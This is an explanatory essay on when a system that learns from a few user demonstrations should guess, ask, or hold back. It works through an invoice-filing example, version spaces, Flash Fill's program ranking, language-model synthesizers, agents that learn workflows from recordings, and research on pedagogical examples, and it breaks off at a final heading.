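# When a learner should ask rather than guess what a few demonstrations meant

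## What a few demonstrations leave open

In programming by demonstration, a person performs a task or supplies a few finished cases of it, and software works out a general procedure from them. The closely related term "programming by example" covers systems that learn from inputs paired with their wanted outputs. Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, works this way. Someone types a surname and first name in the wanted order beside one or two full names, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. Gulwani and Jain (2019), in *Programming by Examples*, estimate that 99% of computer users do not know how to program, and for most of them giving an example is far easier than writing a formal specification.

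Language-model agents now learn from recordings too. According to Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026), OpenAI shipped a feature on 18 June 2026 that records a user performing a workflow on a Mac and turns the recording into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for its agent Codex. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported that Anthropic brought a similar feature to Claude a month later. In *ALLOY* (2025), a study of agents that learn workflows from demonstrations, participants found showing more natural than prompting. One complained of prompts that "You have to tell it exactly what to do."

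A recording leaves out a good deal, though, so both companies ask users to supplement it. The guide to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* advises them to name the inputs that might vary and afterwards to add hidden preferences, such as naming conventions. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking through the work, because the screen does not show how a person chooses between two options. *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty as separating the rules of a workflow from details specific to one occasion.

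Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) described an experiment in which a researcher, hidden behind a screen, played a software agent called Turvy. Users taught Turvy to write bibliography headings from an author's surname and the last two digits of the year. For a thesis from 1988, one user typed "88". Turvy took this for fixed text and offered to type "88" again for the next entry. The typing alone was consistent with either fixed text or digits from the year, but the user had said aloud that these were digits of the date.

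### The invoice example

Suppose a user drags two unpaid invoices, one for $12,400 and the other for $15,000, into a folder called Review. A software assistant, the learner, has to deal with the invoices that arrive next. The user may want a second look at anything over $10,000, at unpaid invoices of any size, or at every invoice, and may have only just started moving them.

Each of the two moves is a *demonstration*: a worked case the person supplies, such as an input with its wanted output or a recorded action. An *interpretation* is a rule, program or goal that fits every demonstration so far. The *version space* is the set of all interpretations still consistent with the demonstrations. If H is the set of rules the learner can represent, and the demonstrations pair inputs x₁, …, xₙ with results y₁, …, yₙ, then the version space is

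V = { h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i }.

An interpretation is either in this set or not, but the learner can also consider some interpretations more probable than others. The *posterior* consists of the probabilities it gives the interpretations after seeing the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an interpretation h after demonstrations D is proportional to p(h) × p(D | h). Here p(h), the prior, is the probability the learner gave h before the demonstrations, and p(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability of those demonstrations if h is right. In the invoice example, the posterior is 0.6 for "over $10,000", 0.3 for "unpaid" and 0.1 for "every invoice".

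These numbers are assumed for the example, but where a real learner would get them matters. Under all three rules, the user would certainly move both invoices, so each rule has a likelihood of 1. The demonstrations ruled out other candidates, such as "paid invoices" or "over $13,000", but did not change the relative probabilities of the three remaining rules. "Over $10,000" leads only because of what the learner assumed about offices before it saw any demonstrations. A third unpaid invoice for $18,000 would not help either, because it also fits all three rules. An invoice that the user looked at and left in the inbox might help, and Lieberman and Maulsby recommended that agents take note of what a user does not do.

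The two cases are not enough to conclude that payment status matters to the user and amount does not, even though both invoices were unpaid and their amounts differed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a paper on teaching robots, explains that a feature may vary because the user is indifferent to it or because the user did not emphasize it enough, and the recorded behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

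To predict what should happen to a new invoice, the learner adds up the probabilities of the rules that would put it in Review. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the general form, which averages the rules' predictions, weighting each by the rule's posterior probability. The results for four new invoices follow.

| New invoice | Over $10,000 (0.6) | Unpaid (0.3) | Every invoice (0.1) | Probability of Review |
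|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: $200, unpaid | no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| Y: $14,000, paid | yes | no | yes | 0.7 |
| W: $200, paid | no | no | yes | 0.1 |
| Z: $20,000, unpaid | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The learner knows what to do with Z even though it doesn't know the rule. It is equally uncertain about the rule throughout the table, but how much that uncertainty affects what it should do depends on the invoice.

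### Why so many rules fit

Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* gives an example in which a learner has to predict on which days a man called Aldo enjoys a water sport. Each day is described by six attributes, such as sky, wind and humidity, which makes 96 possible days. The learner considers only the 973 rules that fix some attributes and ignore the rest. Four labelled days leave a version space of six rules, all of which fit those four days. The six rules give the same answer for some new days, but they split three against three on one and two against four on another.

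Demonstrations can only choose among rules that the learner already considers possible. Four examples removed more than 99% of the candidates because the learner had excluded nearly every other rule in advance. Mitchell also shows that without this restriction, when any set of days may be the right one, there are 2⁹⁶ candidate rules. For every consistent rule that includes an unseen day, another rule is identical except that it leaves that day out, and both fit the demonstrations equally well. So however many examples the learner has had, exactly half of the version space includes any given unseen day and half excludes it.

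The list of three rules for the invoices is an assumption of this kind. The user may have meant a rule that isn't on the list, such as "invoices from this supplier", and no calculation over the three rules would reveal that.

Photo-editing software faces the same ambiguity. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a questioning tool called Socrates, describes a user named Alice who wants to blur every face but her own in a photo collection. She provides one edited photo, with her face clear and her friends' faces blurred. "Blur everyone except Alice" fits this photo, but so do "blur everyone who is not smiling", "blur everyone who is not blonde" and "blur everyone who is not leftmost". On another photo, where Alice looks serious and a friend smiles, the smile rule would blur Alice and leave the friend's face clear.

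### Guess, ask or leave it

Mistakes like this cause problems, but avoiding them takes effort. Lieberman and Maulsby cite the researcher Potter's criterion that the benefit of automating a task should outweigh the effort of teaching the machine and the risk that it gets the task wrong. The same trade-off arises on a smaller scale with each new invoice. The learner can guess whether the invoice belongs in Review and act on that guess, ask the user, or leave the invoice for the user to file.

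Suppose a wrong guess takes up 10 minutes of the user's time, a question 1, and leaving the invoice for the user 3. Assume too that the user answers correctly and that wrong guesses in either direction are equally bad, though a real office would probably mind more about a large invoice that escaped review. For X the better guess is "not Review", which is wrong with probability 0.4, so it takes up an expected 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes. The same calculation applies to the other invoices.

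| Invoice | Better guess | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Cost of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | not Review | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | Review | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| W | not Review | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | Review | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The learner should ask about X and Y but file Z without asking. For W, guessing and asking are equally good. A learner that picks the option with the smallest loss each time has a total loss of 3, compared with 4 for one that always asks, 8 for one that always guesses and 12 for one that leaves everything to the user.

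Leaving an invoice alone is never the best choice in this table, because asking always has a lower figure. If the user can't answer, leaving X alone is better than filing it (3 against 4), the two options are equal for Y, and W and Z are still worth filing. The figures slightly understate the value of asking because they treat each invoice separately. If the user replies that X does belong in Review, that answer removes "over $10,000" from the version space and also changes the learner's view of Y.

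### Noise and incomplete requests

Ambiguity about the rule is easy to confuse with noise, which is error or chance variation in the demonstrations. The user's two moves are ambiguous because they fit three rules, even if the user intended both moves. An example of noise is a slip of the mouse that drops a paid $900 invoice into Review.

After the slip, a learner that keeps a strict version space rules out "over $10,000" and "unpaid", because neither fits the new case, and is left with "every invoice". If the user meant "over $10,000", the learner has permanently ruled out the right rule. A learner that keeps a posterior can recover from the error if it allows for errors. Suppose it assumes that the user misfiles one invoice in twenty. After the slip, the probability of "every invoice" rises from 0.1 to about 0.68, and that of "over $10,000" falls from 0.6 to about 0.21. If the user then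 leaves another small paid invoice in the inbox, the probabilities return to exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Additional ordinary demonstrations average out noise, but ambiguity about the goal can remain after any number of flawless ones if they all resemble the first two. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested a learner on optimal demonstrations that varied in how ambiguous they were about the goal. The learner requested more additional demonstrations when the ones it had were more ambiguous.

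Different kinds of uncertainty can produce the same probability. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, the predicted chance of heads is one half if a coin is known to be fair, and also one half if every possible bias is equally likely. Similarly, the 0.4 for invoice X could describe a user with a fixed rule that the learner has not identified, or a user who sends small unpaid invoices to Review about four times in ten, on a whim. Asking about the rule is useful only with the first user, because the second does not have one.

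An incomplete verbal request poses a different problem from a demonstration. Someone who types "move the unpaid invoices" has specified the invoices but not the folder, so the learner can detect the gap and ask where to move them. Lieberman and Maulsby draw a similar distinction between partial specifications, which are unambiguous as far as they go, and hints, which the agent has to interpret. In a demonstration, the learner has to work out that there is something to ask about, because each invoice has an amount, a sender, a date and a payment status, any of which might be the reason for the move or merely coincidental. The distinction is less clear in practice because words can also be ambiguous, as in "the big invoices", which gives no threshold.

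### Five views

A learner's *asking policy* is the rule it uses to choose between asking, acting and holding back. An engineer can write one by hand or train a model to learn one. There are five main views on what the policy should be.

On one view, the learner should act at once on the most likely interpretation and let the user correct it, which for invoice Y means filing it in Review. Another view assumes that people choose demonstrations in order to teach, so the learner should favour the rule that an informative teacher would have illustrated with those cases. Someone who wanted every invoice in Review would be unlikely to pick two large unpaid ones to show it. Barnaby and colleagues would have the learner keep asking until all the remaining programs behave identically. On a decision-theoretic view, the learner should ask only when the answer is expected to improve the outcome enough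 to justify the burden of asking. On the most cautious view, the learner should act only when every remaining interpretation gives the same result, so it would act on only Z among the four new invoices.

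## The case for guessing and letting the user correct

A learner that always acts on its likeliest interpretation files invoice Y, the paid one for $14,000, in Review. This guess has a 70% chance of being right, in which case the user does nothing. If it is wrong, the user drags the invoice back to the inbox, and that move is a new demonstration. "Over $10,000" and "every invoice" would both have put Y in Review, so the correction rules them out and leaves only "unpaid". Asking "Does this one go in Review?" would have given the learner the same information, but would also have interrupted the user the 70% of the time that the guess was right.

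People can often judge a result without understanding the rule behind it. Someone who sees "Do. Oliver" in a column of doctors' names can tell at once that something went wrong. The rule itself is harder to judge. Microsoft once let users of a data-extraction tool see the program it had inferred, and *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) quotes one expert's reaction: "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." A question about a single case doesn't require the user to understand the program, but the user still has to stop and work out the answer.

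People who help each other with spreadsheets already work by guess and correction. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a forum thread in which a user wanted to extract a 12-character code from long lines of text. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]". The user tried this, but it failed on the second line. The expert's next program located the code by the first hyphen, but it failed on the third line, where a name also contained a hyphen. A third program searched for the pattern ???-???-????, and the user was satisfied.

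The user could hardly have warned the expert about the awkward lines, because those lines were awkward only for particular programs. The expert also didn't need to find the single correct rule. A program that required digits in place of the question marks would have given the same results on that spreadsheet, so asking about the difference would have wasted the user's time. But a few rounds on the forum could take days. Gulwani's software, the basis of Flash Fill, reduced each round to a fraction of a second.

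### How Flash Fill represents the possibilities

Flash Fill searches for programs in a small language designed for text. Each program joins pieces that are either fixed text or stretches copied from an input cell. It can define where a copied stretch starts and ends by counting characters or by a pattern, such as "just after the first hyphen". Loops repeat a step, which is how "International Business Machines" becomes "IBM", and conditions let one program treat several formats differently. Gulwani left out arithmetic and much else that a general programming language offers, which kept the search fast.

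Even in this small language, many programs can fit a single example. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who typed "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger". The "M" has to be fixed text, since the input contains no "m". The "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text too, but the software also found more than 1,000 ways to take it from the name, for instance as the first letter or the last. It found more than 10,000 ways to copy "Roger". Each way of producing the "r" can be combined with each way of copying the name, so more than 10 million programs fit this one example. Mayer and colleagues report that the number can reach 10³⁰ on other tasks.

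No computer could list that many programs, so the software stores the parts they share. The data structure is known as a *version space algebra*. Suppose that 20 descriptions of a start position and 30 descriptions of an end position fit the example. Any start can go with any end, which gives 20 × 30 = 600 programs. The software stores only the 20 + 30 = 50 descriptions, with a note that every pairing is valid. In general, for sets of parts E₁, …, Eₖ that combine freely,

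programs represented = |E₁| × … × |Eₖ|, while parts stored = |E₁| + … + |Eₖ|.

An output made of eleven such pieces would need 550 stored parts and would represent 600¹¹ programs, or about 3.6 × 10³⁰.

The software also has to consider how to divide the output into pieces. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, counting the space, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to cut it, but they all use the same 45 stretches of text. The software therefore works out how to produce each stretch only once and stores the results as links in a network whose nodes are the positions between characters. Each path from the start of the output to its end represents a family of programs.

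When the user supplies another example, the software builds a second structure and keeps what the two have in common, again without listing any programs. Suppose the user types "Mr. Simon" beside "Simon". This eliminates nearly all of the original 10 million programs, including every one that copied the "r" from the input, because "Simon" has no "r". If no single program fits all the examples, the software sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that separates the groups.

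### How it picks one

Flash Fill still has to choose which of the remaining programs to run. Gulwani wrote the first ranking rules by hand, following Occam's razor, so programs with fewer pieces ranked higher. Copying text from the input ranked above inserting fixed text, on the reasoning that fixed text would be unlikely to appear in the input by chance. Positions defined by patterns ranked above positions defined by counting characters.

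Sensible preferences can combine badly. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017) describes a user who types "Dr. Rebecca" beside "Rebecca". The software takes the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of the name, so on the next row it turns "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". A preference for treating single letters as fixed text would correct this, but it would cause an error in another of Singh and Gulwani's examples, where "Mark Sipser" becomes "M.Sipser" and the "M" has to come from the name.

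Singh and Gulwani therefore learned the ranking from past tasks. Each program receives a score that is a weighted sum of its features, such as the length of a copied piece, whether its neighbours are fixed text and how common its pattern is. The training needs no hand-labelled programs. If a past task has several examples, a program that fits all of them counts as right, and a program that fits one but not all counts as wrong. The training adjusts the weights to reduce

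loss = Σ sign(highest score of a wrong program − highest score of a right program),

where the sum runs over the examples. Because this function jumps between values, Singh and Gulwani used a smooth approximation that gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, could handle. Only one right program has to come first, so the order of the others doesn't matter.

They tested this on 175 tasks from Excel's product team and help forums. In one trial, they trained on 30% of the tasks and tested on the other 123, with up to five examples for each.

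| Result on 123 test tasks | Hand-set ranking | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
| Learned from at most two | 18 | 110 |
| Failed or needed all five | 72 | 4 |

Over ten such trials, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.49. The rate of 91 in 123, or 74%, is good evidence that a first guess can usually be right. It also shows how much the case for guessing depends on the ranking, because both columns describe the same language and version space. According to *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from one example.

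In the 2017 work, a ranking learned from program structure alone still produced "Do. Oliver". The work added evidence from what the programs do. The faulty program copied overlapping parts of "Rebecca", which intended programs seldom do. The learner can also use the rows the user hasn't filled in, which takes no effort from the user. In one task, the user turns "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". A program that always adds a bracket would turn "[CPT-115]" into "[CPT-115]]". That result doesn't match the others, so the ranking favours a program that adds a bracket only where one is missing.

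The same system chooses the likeliest set of outputs Y instead of the likeliest program p, adding up weights as the learner did for the new invoices:

P(Y) ∝ Σ exp(θ · φ(p)), summed over the programs that produce Y,

where φ(p) lists the features of p and θ their learned weights. The two choices can differ. If the three invoice rules had probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, "over $10,000" would still be the likeliest rule, and it would leave the small unpaid invoice X in the inbox. The other two rules would both move X to Review, with a combined probability of 0.6. The best guess about an invoice may therefore contradict the best guess about the rule.

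### Correcting a result or a program

Gulwani's prototype for Excel helped the user find wrong guesses. It filled each cell with the top-ranked result but highlighted any cell on which the remaining programs disagreed. If no program gave a result, the prototype entered "??". The user could right-click a cell to choose another candidate or type the right text. The software then relearned from the enlarged set of examples and updated the whole column. On more than 100 tasks, one round was typically enough if the user had started with an example of each format, and no task took more than four rounds.

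Mayer and colleagues' *Program Navigation* interface lets the user correct the program itself. It describes the chosen program in English and offers up to five ranked alternatives for each part. In their example, a user extracting author lists from a bibliography sees that the extracted text ends in the wrong place. The start position is right, so the user opens only the alternatives for the end position. Pointing at an alternative previews its effect on the document, and the first one is correct.

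This takes little computation with version space algebra, because the software has already stored the possible end positions as a separate set and can replace one without changing the rest of the program. The preview also means the user doesn't have to follow the logic, which in this case ended at the "first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase". Mayer and colleagues admit that even a programmer would not easily have thought of that. Program Navigation reduced errors in their 29-person study, but it depends on the user noticing that something needs correcting.

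### Language models as guessers

A language model can guess by writing an ordinary program that seems to fit the examples. It doesn't need a specially built language or an explicit version space, and its training takes the place of the ranking. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) compared this approach with two older systems, Foofah and Microsoft's Prose. Each task gave one table before and after a transformation and required a function that would do the same to other tables. Zhang and Park then ran the function on a table the model had not used as an example and scored the share of cells it got right, so a partly wrong table still earned credit.

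| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.172 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.471 |
| Prose | 0.473 |
| Foofah | 0.571 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.714 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 0.797 |
| Foofah first, then GPT-4o with retries | 0.863 |

The older systems were specialized. Prose scored 0.949 on its own collection of tasks but below 0.3 on each of the four others, and Foofah scored 0.300 on the Prose collection. GPT-4o did reasonably well on most of the collections and could also use general knowledge, for example to match language names to their standard two-letter codes.

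Small differences in these results aren't very reliable. For one version of GPT-4o with retries, Zhang and Park report an overall average of 0.786, which is lower than any weighted average of its scores on the five collections could be, since those range from 0.813 to 0.876. The models are also old, and current ones write much better code.

Zhang and Park found that ambiguity was behind many failures, and better code alone would not resolve it. In one task, each row of the example table had an item code, a number and an amount, and the aim was to collect the amounts in a single row. The numbers ran 1, 2, 3, 4, and GPT-4o treated them as positions in the new row, which worked on the example. In the test table the numbers were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the program crashed. Retries could not have exposed this mistake, because they checked each program against the same example, which this one already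 fit. A stronger model might guess better, but the improvement would come from better expectations about tables.

### Agents that learn from one recording

Agents that operate a computer make this kind of guess about whole workflows. *ALLOY*, the system whose users preferred showing to prompting, records someone working in a web browser. One language model infers the person's goals from the recording, another groups the clicks and typing into steps, and a third combines the goals and steps into a diagram of subtasks. To reuse the workflow, the person describes what is different this time, such as another brand of phone. Another model then infers which details of the original were specific to that occasion, as the $12,400 may have been in the invoice example, and replaces them with placeholders.

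The user can correct these guesses before or after a run. One participant saw that *ALLOY* had put two independent subtasks in sequence and rearranged them to run in parallel. Another found the wrong departure details in the finished result and rewrote the instruction for that step. Of the 12 people in the study, 9 got a satisfactory result at the first attempt with *ALLOY*, 7 by writing prompts and 10 by building the workflow by hand. These numbers are too small to rank the methods. All 12 later adapted their recorded workflow to a similar task within two attempts.

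*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for desktop software. It records the screen together with every click and keystroke. A model that can read images then describes each step: what was on the screen, what the person probably intended, what they did and what should happen next. A planner uses these descriptions as a guide when it carries out a new task, and it changes the plan if the screen doesn't look as expected.

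Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 361 tasks based on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, a person demonstrated a variant with different details, such as other file names, and the agent then had one attempt at the actual task. It completed 217 (60.1%). On a subset of 30 tasks, a single demonstration raised its success rate from 36.7% to 63.3%. The test is weaker evidence about whether the agent can tell what a person meant, because the agent also received the goal of each new task in words. The agent's most common error was choosing the wrong element on the screen, such as one of several similar icons.

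Neither the ShowUI-Aloha paper nor the ALLOY paper describes a step where the agent asks the user what a demonstration meant. ShowUI-Aloha resolves ambiguity about where to click using the demonstration, the screen layout or fixed rules. ALLOY mentions clarification dialogues only as an idea for future systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides to recording a workflow rely on users to volunteer what the screen doesn't show. Users then have to foresee what the agent might misunderstand, which is as hard as foreseeing the awkward lines in the forum thread.

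### What the view assumes

Guessing works well only if the user notices the errors. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) points out that Flash Fill suits people who can look over a small number of rows and supply another example if something is wrong. Checking a large spreadsheet this way is cumbersome or impossible, and the Excel author John Walkenbach warned that users could easily miss the exceptions. Le and colleagues conclude that ranking "is not a complete solution". Better ranking may even discourage checking, since a user who has seen fifty correct rows has less reason to read the next fifty.

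The user must also be able to undo the error. Retyping a cell in Excel takes seconds, and an invoice in the wrong folder is easy to move back. Newer agents can do things that are harder to reverse. The tasks in the *ALLOY* study included posting to social media, and Zhang and colleagues show ShowUI-Aloha booking an air ticket. A correction may teach the agent the right rule, but people may already have read the post.

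Finally, the user has to be there to catch the mistakes. People often save a workflow so it can run unattended, and a wrong rule then keeps producing errors until someone looks. If four paid invoices like Y arrive each weekday and the user opens the Review folder only on Friday evening, the learner may have misfiled 20 before the first correction.

The learner can also mistake the user's absence for approval. Suppose the right rule is "unpaid", but the learner files invoice Y in Review, and the user never sees it. The learner takes the lack of a correction as approval. Because "unpaid" would have left Y in the inbox, the learner removes that rule from the version space and raises the probability of the wrong rule, "over $10,000", from 0.6 to about 0.86.

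## The case for reading demonstrations as chosen to teach

So far the learner has treated the two invoices in Review as cases that happened to come up, so they didn't favour any of the three remaining rules. But if the user picked them from a full inbox, the choice is evidence against "every invoice". A learner that accounts for this learns more from each demonstration and may need to ask fewer questions.

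### The size principle

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish several ways in which a learner's examples can arise. In weak sampling, cases come up regardless of the rule, and the person only labels them. In strong sampling, the person draws at random from the cases that the rule covers. If a rule h covers |h| cases, each has a probability of 1/|h|, so for n independent draws

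p(D | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if h covers all n examples, and 0 otherwise.

Examples that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one therefore favour the narrow one, which psychologists call the size principle. Suppose one rule covers 10 cases and another covers the same 10 and 90 more, and the learner initially considers them equally likely. Any one of the shared 10 has a 1/10 chance of being the example under the narrow rule and a 1/100 chance under the broad rule, so seeing one makes the odds 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. A second example from the shared 10 raises the odds to 100 to 1, because both examples would be unlikely to fall among those 10 cases if the broad rule were correct.

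In the invoice example, the effect depends on what else is in the inbox. If it holds 100 invoices, of which 20 are over $10,000 and 40 are unpaid, two random draws raise the probability of "over $10,000" from 0.6 to 0.88. A third large unpaid invoice, which had no effect under weak sampling, would raise it to 0.94.

### A teacher and a learner who anticipate each other

Teaching takes more than drawing valid examples at random. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to convey "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable as random draws, but the first would probably suggest "the number 2".

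In Shafto and colleagues' model, the teacher favours examples d that would lead the learner to the right rule h, and the learner interprets the examples on that basis:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × p(h)

The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the best examples. At 0 the teacher picks any valid example at random, and at very high values the teacher always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. The two formulas depend on each other, so one way to solve them is to start with a learner who takes examples literally and then apply the formulas in turn.

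Suppose the user can move one of the four invoices X, Y, W and Z, and imagines a learner that starts with no preference among the rules. Each cell below shows three steps of the calculation.

| Invoice moved to Review | Over $10,000 | Unpaid | Every invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z: large, unpaid | 0.33 → 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Y: large, paid | 0.50 → 0.60 → 0.74 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.21 → 0.26 |
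| X: small, unpaid | 0 | 0.50 → 0.60 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.21 → 0.26 |
| W: small, paid | 0 | 0 | 1 → 0.43 → 1 |

1. The literal learner divides its belief equally among the rules that fit, so the first numbers in each row add up to 1. Z fits all three rules, and each gets 0.33.
2. The teacher compares the examples available for a given rule. For "over $10,000", Z would give the literal learner a 0.33 chance of finding the rule and Y a 0.50 chance. Dividing by their total gives 0.40 and 0.60, and the second numbers in each column add up to 1.
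3. The learner who expects teaching compares the rules again, using the teacher's probabilities. For Z these are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.14, which become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.15 after division by their total.

Moving Z lowers the probability of "every invoice" from 0.33 to 0.15, because W would have shown that rule much better. Repeating the steps until the probabilities stop changing lowers it to 0.07. The other two rules remain equally likely. A good teacher would probably have moved a large paid invoice to show "over $10,000" or a small unpaid one to show "unpaid", but the user did neither.

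Both of the user's actual demonstrations were large unpaid invoices like Z. If the learner starts from its earlier probabilities, its conclusion depends on how it thinks the user picked those demonstrations.

| Assumption about the user | Over $10,000 | Unpaid | Every invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took whatever came up | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drew at random from invoices the rule covers | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
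| Chose invoices to teach the rule | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

People choose examples roughly as the model predicts, at least in simple games. Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to teach the position of a rectangle by marking two points on a board. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of the points outside were in the band nearest its edge. Other students, told that a teacher had picked the points, drew rectangles with the points in the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not. A learner needs six well-placed points to be certain of a rectangle but can make a strong guess from two opposite corners.

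### Tests with people and synthesizers

Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, built this reasoning into a program synthesizer, a system that searches for programs that fit a user's examples. Linguists use "pragmatic" for inferring what a speaker means from the choice of words as well as their literal content. Each program drew one of 17,976 possible patterns of coloured chickens and pigs on a seven-by-seven grid. Each of 48 participants placed one symbol at a time to get two "robots" to reproduce ten patterns. The literal robot guessed at random among the programs that fitted, while the pragmatic robot also considered why the person might have chosen those symbols.

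Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Some discovered they could mark opposite corners of a pattern and let the robot infer its size. With the literal robot, they also had to mark blank squares to show where the pattern stopped.

But a robot that guesses at random is a weak baseline, because real systems such as Flash Fill rank their candidates. Pu and colleagues also compared the pragmatic robot with one that used a simple handwritten preference among patterns. A simulated teacher needed 3.34 symbols with the pragmatic robot and 3.8 with the other. A sensible ranking may therefore provide much of the same benefit, although the pragmatic robot didn't need handwritten preferences or data from past users.

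In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) tested the approach on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The strings "0000" and "0010" fit both "any string of zeros and ones" and "any string ending in 0". A pragmatic synthesizer ranks the second pattern higher, because someone who meant the first would probably have included a string ending in 1.

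Thirty people took part. The half who could give only matching strings conveyed the right pattern in 57 of 60 tasks with the pragmatic synthesizer and in 29 of 60 with a literal one that again chose at random. The other half could also give strings that did not match, and their success rates with the two synthesizers were almost equal, at 98% and 97%. But people found these counterexamples hard to think of, and across the study they needed a median of two examples with the pragmatic synthesizer and five with the literal one. A learner that asks "Should this one match too?" could get a counterexample without making the user invent it, so the pragmatic synthesizer might lose some of its advantage if the literal learner asked good questions.

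The exact calculation compares every program with every possible example, so Vaithilingam and colleagues limited their study to 350 patterns. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) belongs to a line of work on reducing this computation. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023), Vaduguru, Fried and Pu instead trained neural networks to approximate the calculation. For each target pattern, one network proposed examples and another proposed rival patterns that a learner might infer. The system kept the examples that best distinguished the target from its rivals, then trained both networks on them.

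In a test with 11 people and much more varied patterns, the resulting synthesizer found the right pattern within ten examples 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a version trained on random examples and 59% for one fine-tuned on examples that people had written to teach. Learning from simulated teachers therefore worked about as well as learning from human ones. But about a third of the attempts still failed, so even users who were trying to be informative often left the system with the wrong pattern.

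### When the person is not teaching

All these participants knew that their only job was to teach a rule, but someone recording an ordinary hour of office work may just process whichever two invoices come next. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the demonstrator means to convey something as well as complete the task.

*Showing versus Doing* compared people doing a task with people demonstrating it. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, knowing which colours were safe and which lost them points. Some were only trying to score, while others were told that another person would learn from their route. The second group wandered over several safe colours and doubled back to show that they were safe. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. A standard learning algorithm learned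 the tiles' values better from the teaching routes, even though it assumed that people were only pursuing points.

Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching can do harm. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. A person who is just walking somewhere might do this half the time even if the grass were allowed, whereas a teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed. If the grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden beforehand, a literal robot concludes with probability 2/3 that it is forbidden, while a robot that expects teaching is certain that it is.

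Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of error is at least as costly as the opposite one. Let U be the result that a person and a learner achieve together, with the person either teaching or just acting. Then

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(acting, literal) ≥ U(acting, expects teaching).

The first inequality holds because a learner that expects teaching is the best response to a person who teaches. The second assumes that teaching doesn't hurt a literal learner. The third holds because a literal learner is the best response to a person who is just doing the task. So a teacher with a literal learner does at least as well as a non-teacher with a learner that expects teaching.

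If a person really teaches as the model predicts, a learner that expects teaching still does at least as well as the literal learner. With a mixed group of users, the better choice depends on how many of them teach. The stronger evidence for the literal learner comes from Milli and Dragan's reanalysis of the coloured-tile routes. Even with participants who were trying to teach, the literal learner identified the safe colours slightly more often, although the difference was not statistically significant.

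One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In a simulation of that mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, which was still higher than the literal learner's. The real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

Giving the learner a more realistic model, in which people teach only part of the time, didn't improve its accuracy. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about goals. In their example, the learner wrongly assumes that two goals are equally common. The less accurate model of behaviour happens to offset that mistake, so the learner identifies the goals better with that model.

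These results favour encouraging the user to teach over having the learner assume that the user is teaching. The coloured-tile experiment suggests that an instruction such as "choose cases that show what matters" could improve the demonstrations even for a literal learner. If the user ignored the instruction, it would do less harm than a learner wrongly assuming that the user was teaching.

### Which questions it can replace

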